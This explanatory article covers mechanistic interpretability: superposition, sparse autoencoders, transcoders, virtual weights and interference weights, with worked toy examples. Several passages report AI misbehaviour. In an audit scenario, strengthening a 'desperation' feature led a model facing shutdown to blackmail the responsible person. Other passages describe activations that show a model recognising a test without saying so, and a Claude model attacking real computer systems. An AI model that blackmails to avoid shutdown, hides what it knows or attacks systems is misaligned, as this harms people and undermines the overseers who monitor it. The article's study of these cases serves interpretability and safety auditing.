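# From features to circuits: how interference weights complicate tracing a neural network's computation

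## What are features, circuits and superposition?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers don't write the procedure that a trained network follows. They design a training process, which produces the procedure by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. The field's name is fairly recent, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes in its history studies from the 1980s of how small networks spread one concept over several units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe their team's two-step approach at the AI company Anthropic. The team first identifies features, the interpretable building blocks of the computation, and then works out the circuits through which those features produce an output.

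### Activations, weights and the transformer

A neural network's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input. A neuron multiplies each activation it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations of a layer form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron.

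Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, then writes to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

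Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and both add to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head calculates how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier one, then copies a transformed version of the information there to the current position. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It maps the stream to a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies the nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream.

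After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss measures how poor the prediction was. The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training lowers the average loss.

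Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a very small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights in all. Its loss after training was about 3.3, compared with about 8.3 for assigning every token equal probability.

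Researchers can record every neuron in a neural network at once and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. In ablation, they remove a feature, weight or component, often by setting it to zero, and run the network again to see what changes. If the loss rises, the missing part was helping. This is stronger evidence than seeing a neuron become active at the right moments, which shows only a correlation. But ablation can understate a mechanism's importance, because several mechanisms often work in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a mechanism can matter even when the output does not strictly depend on it.

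### Features and the circuits they form

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this text is in French". Researchers also use the word for a unit that has learned to detect such a property. If the feature is present, the activation vector extends some way along that direction, and the distance gives the feature's strength. When several features are present, their contributions add up. For features with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions w₁, w₂ and so on, the activation vector is

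h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The inner product of a vector and a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when the two point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when the angle between them is more than a right angle. A neuron's weighted sum is an inner product, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. This is one reason to expect networks to store information as directions.

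The idea took its present form in research on image-recognition networks, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features are the basic units of a network and that weights connect them into circuits. It describes many concepts well, but not all of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that some models represent certain things in other ways, and notes that the field still lacks a satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

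A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they compute something. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, form an interpretable circuit. Olah and colleagues examined the weights from an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one of the same orientation. The positive weights formed the shape of a curve, so the later detector activates when the earlier one detects short stretches of curve at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation had negative weights and so suppressed the later detector. The researchers then set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, based on their explanation of how it worked, and the copy behaved much like the original. They also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

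### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Curve detectors are convenient because each one is a single neuron with a single meaning. Many other neurons have several meanings, and researchers call them polysemantic. Another neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make weights very hard to interpret because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

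The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

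In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

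Suppose that the pentagon's five directions each have length one and that only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The inner products with the five directions are then 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 for each of the two on the far side. The last four readings should be zero, and their nonzero values are interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a ReLU removes the interference, but also weakens the signal for feature 1 to 0.69. Now suppose that features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1. Their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them. Feature 2 reads 0.62 and features 1 and 3 read 0.19 each, so the same filter keeps feature 2, which is absent, and removes the two that are present. Superposition works well only if such coincidences are rare, which requires the features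 to be sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network's feature directions can be perfectly separate but not line up with its neurons, in which case every neuron responds to a mixture of features. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained models under constraints that ruled out superposition. Individual neurons still had several meanings, because a neuron that covers two cases ambiguously can lower the loss more than one that covers a single case cleanly.

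### Recovering the features

If features do not correspond to individual neurons, researchers need another way to find them. Their main tools are small auxiliary networks that they train on the activations of the model they are studying.

A sparse autoencoder converts one layer's activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, then approximately rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the active features. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on one that split the layer into 4,096 features.

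A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes in the *input* of an MLP layer and puts out a prediction of that layer's *output*, so it serves as a wide, sparsely active substitute for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They then inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which, and judged 41 and 38 of them interpretable. The gap is too small to show that transcoders give clearer features, but it suggests that they give up no clarity. (Cross-layer transcoders, a later variant, have features that can write to several layers.)

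Researchers disagree about how far these tools reveal a model's own features. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats their results as direct evidence of superposition. It argues that researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations have far fewer dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. That many directions would have to overlap, but the argument assumes that the model itself uses them, and the researcher decides in advance how many an autoencoder may have. Shi and colleagues give another reason for caution. They report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is well supported, and most methods for tracing circuits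 rely on it.

### Virtual weights

In an image classifier, you can read the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers directly from the model. Two features in different layers of a transformer have no such weight, because they are connected only through the residual stream. But since the stream only adds, you can calculate the strength of their direct connection by multiplying the matrices along the path. Elhage and colleagues (2021) called the results virtual weights.

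For transcoder features the calculation is short. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction it reads from the stream, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes. The virtual weight from an earlier feature to a later one is the inner product of what the first writes and what the second reads:

virtual weight = (decoder vector of the earlier feature) · (encoder vector of the later feature)

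Multiplying the virtual weight by the earlier feature's current strength gives that feature's direct contribution to the later one. If the virtual weight is 0.5 and the earlier feature is active at strength 3, it adds 1.5 to the sum that determines whether the later feature becomes active. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the strength changes with every input, while the virtual weight stays the same. This contribution excludes any influence that travels through attention heads or other features.

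The same calculation works between tokens and features, with a token's embedding in place of the decoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues applied it to one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by the strength of its connection to that feature. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. The weights alone therefore suggested what the feature detects, without running the model on a sentence.

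Researchers would like to do this for an entire network. Turner and colleagues want to read a network like a computer program, with an account of each part that holds in every context. Virtual weights seem the natural thing to read, but when features share too few dimensions, some of the connections between them serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Once researchers have the features, can they read the computation from the connections between them?

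## Why does knowing what a network represents not show how it computes?

A list of active features shows what information is present at some point in a network, but not how later layers use that information, or whether they use it at all. For example, a feature for French text can be active while a model adds two numbers but play no part in the addition. To explain how the model gets the sum, a researcher has to know which features affect which others along the way.

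### Active features that make no difference

Researchers usually describe a feature by the passages of text that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it directly promotes. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner found that features can look alike in both respects and still affect a model's behaviour differently.

The researchers asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word. Several cross-layer transcoder features for green became active, and two of them, A and B, seemed almost interchangeable. Both responded strongly to passages about green in computer code and promoted green-related tokens. They were also in similar middle layers and active on the same token of the question. The researchers then used steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. Inhibiting feature B changed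 the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting feature A did not change it.

To find out why, the researchers ranked the later features that each one connects to by virtual weight, adjusted for how often the features are active together. Feature A connects most strongly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Feature B connects most strongly to a wider range of features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". If this interpretation was right, feature A should matter when the answer is a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

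So feature A affects the model's output, but apparently not its answer to the question about grass. The unchanged answer doesn't prove that feature A contributed nothing there, because other features may have made up for its loss. The successful prediction about hex codes suggests that the downstream connections contain information missing from the usual descriptions.

The researchers next collected 10 groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. In the group for a prompt about the colour of a sapphire, all three features appeared at first to be about blue. Their downstream connections suggested that one was for colours in general, one for the red-green-blue system that computers use, and one for naming the colour blue. Only inhibiting the feature for naming blue changed the answer to "red".

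Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then ranked the candidates in each group from most to least likely to be the one that mattered. The researchers varied the information it received and scored the position it gave to the correct feature:

normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that the correct feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

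| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text passages | 0.457 |
| Text passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Text passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did little better than chance with the text passages alone, and the promoted tokens hardly helped. The downstream features helped more, but the gain was modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 puts the correct feature at an average position of about 2.4, compared with 2.8 for the text passages alone. The test was small. The researchers also chose groups whose members looked alike but behaved differently, so the test can't show how common such cases are.

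Features that look alike can mislead a safety auditor. The researchers used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation and strengthened each in turn. Strengthening one made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. That feature was also the only one whose downstream features suggested acting out of desperation. The others led to features for discussing it. An auditor who relied on the usual descriptions could easily have monitored the wrong feature.

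Feature A at least had a use on some prompts, but a method can also produce readable features for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, because sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They propose treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

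### Features of the activations and features of the model

A standard sparse autoencoder is trained without any information about what later layers do with the activations. Critics therefore distinguish between features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, and features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. They argue that an autoencoder may find only features of the activations.

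One reason is that activations contain patterns from the data, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The network may treat x and y as unrelated and make no use of the curve. A researcher who studies the activations will still find the curve and may think the network has learned it. Real text contains far more such patterns than any model can use, so fully understanding a model's activations could be harder than understanding the model itself.

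An autoencoder may also divide information more or less finely than the network does. For example, if the activations lie on a curve that winds through ten dimensions, an autoencoder with 500 features could cut the curve into 500 short segments and give each one a feature. The network's later layers might instead use 100 directions, which distinguish points coarsely along most of the curve and very finely along the few stretches that matter for its task. The two sets of features would have little in common, and the activations alone don't show which stretches matter. In practice, autoencoders trained on the activations entering the first layer of GPT-2 small find features that similarly cut up a curve representing each token's position in the text.

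Training autoencoders to use few active features causes another mismatch. A network might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers might read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder could describe each object with two active features, such as "blue" and "square". But it needs only one if it has a feature for each of the four combinations, and its training favours that solution. Researchers could force it to separate colour from shape, but only if they already knew that the network did so.

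The last problem is that the computation itself can create directions that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer approximates x² by adding up the activations of ten ReLU neurons with suitable weights. The result depends on only one direction in the neurons' ten-dimensional space, and not on the nine perpendicular to it. Training an autoencoder on the ten activations does not favor the direction that matters. In this small case, that direction can be read from the layer's output weights. But suppose a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each neuron then takes part in 20 functions on average, and each function can create several unused directions. Those directions would tend to be active on the same inputs as the useful one, so they could look meaningful to someone reading the text that activates them.

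These constructed examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The study of lookalike features doesn't show how often either, because its features came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose training already uses some information about computation. But this also makes its result more striking, because even features from a tool built to capture computation were hard to tell apart until the researchers followed their connections.

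### Two sets of features in the same activations

A network may have no single correct set of features, although the critics' examples so far assume that it has one, which an autoencoder may fail to find. Suppose a language model has a feature for each of a thousand animals and stores them in a 50-dimensional part of its activations. The 50 dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, so each animal's direction is a combination of attributes. Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions, for instance to recall facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may trigger someone's allergy. Some circuits that read size have nothing to do with animals, because the model also uses the size direction for houses and economies.

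The difficulty already appears with two attributes. Let size and furriness be directions of length one at right angles to each other, and let the elephant direction be 0.8 × size − 0.6 × furriness, which also has length one. If only the elephant feature is active, with strength 1, a circuit that reads the elephant direction receives 1, and a circuit that reads size receives 0.8. Both circuits read the same activation vector, and there are two ways to write it:

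h = 1 × elephant

h = 0.8 × size − 0.6 × furriness

Each line is a complete description of h. Listing all three features at these strengths would give 2h, twice the actual vector. Halving the strengths would correct the total, but then no feature would have the strength that the circuits read. The elephant circuit would seem to get half its input from the elephant feature and the other half from the attributes.

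A researcher who draws a diagram of the full model therefore has to choose between animals and attributes as its features. With animals, the circuit for a fact about elephants looks simple, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections, all of them needed. With attributes, the size circuit has one connection, but the elephant circuit has fifty. No single list of features makes both circuits easy to recognise, even though each circuit is simple and every feature in the example is an ordinary direction.

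Some researchers object that this model has no real concept of an elephant, because it couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. In their view, the attributes are the model's true features and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. Defenders of the example accept that the model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. But they argue that some circuits respond to that particular combination, and that a diagram showing only attributes would hide those circuits, much as a diagram of neurons can.

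No one knows how often real models work like this. It could be common, since a large model contains many circuits, and they need not share one set of directions. If so, it may be better to start with the computation, for example by splitting the weights into simple parts and then checking which directions each part reads and writes.

### What a description can get wrong

The critics' examples mostly concern sparse autoencoders, which describe representations. Transcoders describe computation, and this introduces a different kind of error. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) writes that researchers adopted transcoders in 2024 because they made circuits much easier to analyse, and that he underestimated how large a change this was.

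An autoencoder's features are a valid account of the activations if each feature has a clear meaning and together they add up to roughly the right vector. The account might be awkward for studying computation, but Olah thinks it won't mislead anyone. A transcoder's features stand for steps between a layer's input and its output, and those steps can be wrong even when the output is right. Olah compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with the same result. Two procedures that agree on familiar inputs may give different answers on unfamiliar ones, so a researcher with the wrong procedure could make confident but false predictions about the model.

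A transcoder has to match the model's activations after every step, which leaves much less room for it to learn a different procedure than if it had to match only the final answer. Olah shows that transcoders can still learn the wrong mechanism in a simple artificial case, though he calls his note preliminary and has low confidence in all its claims.

His view that an account of representation won't mislead seems to conflict with the critics' examples, but much of the conflict disappears once the claim is specific. The model's activations did contain information about green in the form of feature A, but that feature apparently didn't lead the model to answer "Green". The mistake is to treat the presence of the information as evidence that it led to the answer, and researchers are tempted to do this whenever they explain an answer by listing the active features.

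Researchers still disagree about how much an awkward set of features matters. Olah separates faithfulness, which is whether a description captures the true mechanism, from simplicity, which is whether it does so in the cleanest way. He says many separate features might approximate what is really one continuous, multidimensional feature, as in the example of the winding curve, and he thinks the main problem with this is that it makes the model harder to understand. The critics expect a much bigger problem, because a researcher may never notice a circuit with one connection if the diagram shows it with a thousand.

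### The case for several levels of description

Defenders of activation-based methods reply that a network can be validly described at more than one level. Suppose an autoencoder has found "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red". The diagram is less tidy, but if red things are always squares or circles, the two features together cover every case of red, so a researcher can recover the effect of "red" from the effects of both. They add that researchers can filter out patterns in the data that the network ignores by training the autoencoder on how its features affect the network's output.

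The critics point out that the same defence would work for the network's neurons. The neurons describe a layer's activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature is some combination of them, so in principle a patient researcher could work everything out from there. Researchers look for features to avoid that labour, and if they need information about later layers to find the right ones, then the activations of a single layer were not enough. The critics seem to be right about this, since the defenders' own remedies all use information from elsewhere in the network. But the defenders have a good case that a list of the recognisable concepts a model represents, even with some in the wrong groupings, is far more useful than a list of neurons that nobody can interpret.

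In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, doubts that neurons are so hard to interpret. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron responses have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. If he is right, researchers may not need autoencoders to get readable units, but they would still have to find out how the units interact.

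His essay also revisits a circuit in InceptionV1 that he, Olah and other researchers described in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron uses that combination. The dog neurons' activations contained information about cars in either case, and he changed his interpretation because of what the next layer does with them.

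Researchers need to study representations as well as weights. Someone could know every weight in a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe to use, because that depends on what A and B are.

### Reading representations for safety work

Knowing what a network represents may be enough for some purposes. For example, a monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour it is meant to detect, but the signal doesn't have to cause that behaviour.

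Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how well single neurons detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at such a model's answers could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. A safety team would want to know that the model still represents the knowledge, even though it doesn't use it in its answers.

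Other tools turn activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the vector the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its written output didn't mention one. The researchers needed to support these findings with independent methods because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Such findings are valuable to an auditor, but determining whether the representation changed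 the model's behaviour would require an intervention.

Some tools for reading a network's representations already take account of later computation. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the J++ lens, which lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how a small change in each activation would change later values. An earlier version averaged these tables over many token positions with equal weight, although some were very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and learns to discard the groups that give poor results. It is better than its predecessors at finding the intermediate concepts that a model uses in its reasoning, but it doesn't provide the circuit that produced them.

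The two best-known corporate interpretability teams have both moved towards practical work of this kind. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, using empirical feedback to measure its progress. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into describing models at other levels of abstraction.

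This is partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can learn less from what a model writes, they have a greater need for tools that inspect its activations.

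Lindsey also points to recent cases of unwanted behaviour by AI systems, which Anthropic increasingly has to investigate and explain to the public. In effect, the team concedes that present-day safety work can't wait for a full account of how models work. But its new priorities include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, so the concession doesn't mean that describing what a model represents can replace explaining how it computes. After an incident in which a Claude model attacked real computer systems, for example, investigators want to know what the model's activations represented when it acted and which parts of its context led it to act. To answer the second question, they need evidence about causes.

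## Where do interference weights come from?

Interference weights exist because several features share the same few dimensions. Anything that reads one feature also picks up part of the others, and this leakage appears as a connection when researchers calculate the virtual weights.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has three features and only has to copy the strength of each one to its own output. Without superposition, the right circuit connects each feature to its own output with a weight of 1 and to the other two outputs with a weight of 0. Researchers call this an identity circuit.

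Now suppose the three strengths have to pass through a layer with only two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is to space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. The network adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to get a vector h. It then takes the inner product of h with each direction to recover the strengths. Two directions of length one that are 120 degrees apart have an inner product of −0.5, so these are the virtual weights:

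| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The three 1s are the circuit the task requires, and the six weights of −0.5 are interference weights. A researcher who read the table literally would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two, although the task involves no inhibition.

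Elhage and colleagues used this kind of toy model in 2022 to study how networks store features. In their 2025 note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues interpreted it as a very simple circuit in superposition. If x is the list of feature strengths and the columns of W are the features' directions, then

h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is the bias, a constant the network adds to each output before the ReLU. The product WᵀW is the table of virtual weights. The network stores only the six numbers in W, which determine all nine virtual weights, so training can't adjust one virtual weight without affecting others.

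With the bias at zero, the circuit gives these results:

| Strengths of the three features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the error completely by replacing negative values with zero. This loses nothing because the true strengths are never negative. The small network in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses a ReLU in the same way to clean up inputs that have passed through a random compression. When two features are equally strong, each halves the other's output. A strong feature can reduce a weak one's output to zero, and three equally strong features cancel out because their directions add up to zero.

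These failures matter little if the features are sparse. If each feature is independently active on 5 per cent of inputs, exactly one is active on about 13.5 per cent of inputs, and two or more are active on only 0.7 per cent. This depends on the ReLU. In a case Shi and colleagues discuss, where two features share a single dimension, any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variation in each feature unexplained, however sparse they are. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser.

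### Positive interference

When five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, their overlaps become virtual weights of 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between non-neighbours. A ReLU doesn't remove the positive errors that a feature causes in its neighbours' outputs. A bias of −0.309 reduces those errors to zero, but it also lowers the feature's own output from 1 to 0.691.

Longer directions can compensate for this. If each has length 1.203, every virtual weight grows by a factor of 1.447. A feature's weight to its own output becomes 1.447, and its weights to the others become 0.447 and −1.171. With a bias of −0.447, a feature that is active alone at strength 1 now gives an output of exactly 1, and the other four outputs are 0. Elhage and colleagues found that in their trained models, longer directions offset a slightly negative bias in this way. The output is still too low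 for weaker features. A feature at strength 0.5 gives an output of only 0.28, and one below about 0.31 gives none.

The compensation also makes the weights harder to interpret. The ideal circuit contains only 1s and 0s, but the network has weights of −1.171 where the ideal weight is 0. These cause no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so training does little to remove them. Yet they are larger in magnitude than any weight in the ideal circuit.

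### How much interference is unavoidable

More training can't eliminate interference if the network keeps all its features. Suppose n features share m dimensions, and each has a virtual weight of 1 to its own output. These n weights lie on the diagonal of the table and add up to n. Because the whole table passes through m dimensions, a standard result in linear algebra requires the squares of all its entries to add up to at least n²/m. The diagonal supplies n of this total, so the other n(n − 1) weights have to supply the rest. Their root-mean-square size, which is a kind of average that ignores sign, is therefore at least

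√[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

For three features in two dimensions this is 0.5, exactly the size of the interference weights in the triangle. For 100 features in 20 dimensions it is about 0.20. The network can lower the total by leaving some features out, but it then loses the benefit of representing them.

Larger networks have smaller interference weights, but many more of them. In the model from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions. If the tokens were represented by random vectors of length one, their overlaps would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06. The minimum from the formula is also about 0.06, so random directions are nearly as good as possible by this measure.

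A typical overlap of 0.06 is small next to a real connection of 1, but researchers tend to look at a feature's largest weights first. Among 4,096 chance overlaps with one feature, the largest would be about 0.23, and around 90 would exceed 0.125. Among all 8.4 million pairs of directions, the largest would be about 0.32. A ranked list of connections could therefore begin with several that are due only to chance.

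Real feature directions aren't random, since training can determine where the interference falls. The loss depends only on combinations of features that occur in the data, so a large negative weight between two features that never occur together doesn't increase it. Olah and colleagues saw this in a toy model with two sets of 100 features. On each input, two random features from one set were active and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. So a large interference weight isn't necessarily a sign of poor training, because it can arise between two features precisely because they never occur together.

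### Weight superposition

The identity circuit uses the same directions on both sides, but real circuits connect one set of features to a different set in a later layer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah imagined ideal weights between the features of two layers and asked what happens to those weights when both layers are in superposition.

Let xᵢ be the direction of feature i in the earlier layer and yⱼ the direction of feature j in the later one. To connect them, the network needs a matrix that turns xᵢ into yⱼ. The tensor product of the two directions, written xᵢ ⊗ yⱼ, does this. It is a grid of numbers in which each entry multiplies one entry of xᵢ by one entry of yⱼ. The network's actual weight matrix W is then approximately the sum of these grids, each multiplied by the ideal weight of its connection:

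W = Σ (ideal weight from i to j) × (xᵢ ⊗ yⱼ)

A researcher who knows the features can calculate the virtual weight from feature k to feature l by putting xₖ into this matrix and measuring the result along yₗ. If all the directions have length one, the answer is

virtual weight from k to l = Σ (ideal weight from i to j) × (xᵢ · xₖ) × (yⱼ · yₗ)

The sum covers every pair of features i and j. One term is the ideal weight from k to l, and the rest are interference from the other connections.

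The formula also implies that two connections interfere only if both their source features and their target features overlap. The strength of the interference is the product of the two overlaps. For example, suppose a feature for Hebrew text has an ideal weight of 1 to a feature for Hebrew letters. If a tennis feature overlaps with the Hebrew text feature by 0.3, and a cooking feature overlaps with the Hebrew letters feature by 0.4, the Hebrew connection adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the virtual weight from tennis to cooking. It adds 0.4 to the weight from Hebrew text to cooking, because that connection has the same source. If the tennis and Hebrew text features were at right angles, the Hebrew connection would add nothing to any of the tennis feature's weights.

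Most of these contributions are tiny. With random directions in 256 dimensions, two connections with different sources and different targets typically interfere by about 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.004. But a matrix may hold thousands of connections. If it held 10,000, each with an ideal weight of 1, their contributions to an unrelated virtual weight would partly cancel but still typically add up to about 0.4. A researcher usually can't attribute such a weight to any one connection.

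In the triangle, the formula gives weights of 1.5 and −0.75, which are 1.5 times the values in the earlier table. The weight from each feature to itself rises above 1 because the other two connections each add (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 to it. Olah noted that weights, unlike features, seem able to interfere constructively. He called the account preliminary. It assumes that the small network's weights are a sum of separate contributions, which he and his colleagues later doubted because connections can sometimes share a weight.

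Because of weight superposition, finding the right features isn't enough to trace a network's computation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that even perfect features would have to write to and read from the narrow residual stream, which forces the weights between them into superposition. A better sparse autoencoder or transcoder could clarify the features at each end of a connection without showing whether the connection has a function.

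### Toy models with a known circuit

Nobody knows the ideal weights of a trained language model, so researchers can't compare its virtual weights with them. Olah and colleagues therefore trained toy models on circuits they had chosen. They say that the results are very preliminary and that they have low confidence in them.

The researchers' main example of an identity circuit had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 per cent of inputs. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 connected a feature to itself and the other 9,900 would ideally have been zero. The researchers stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from a real language model. They removed each virtual weight in turn, measured the change in the loss, and coloured a histogram of the weights by that change. Real weights and interference weights differed clearly in size.

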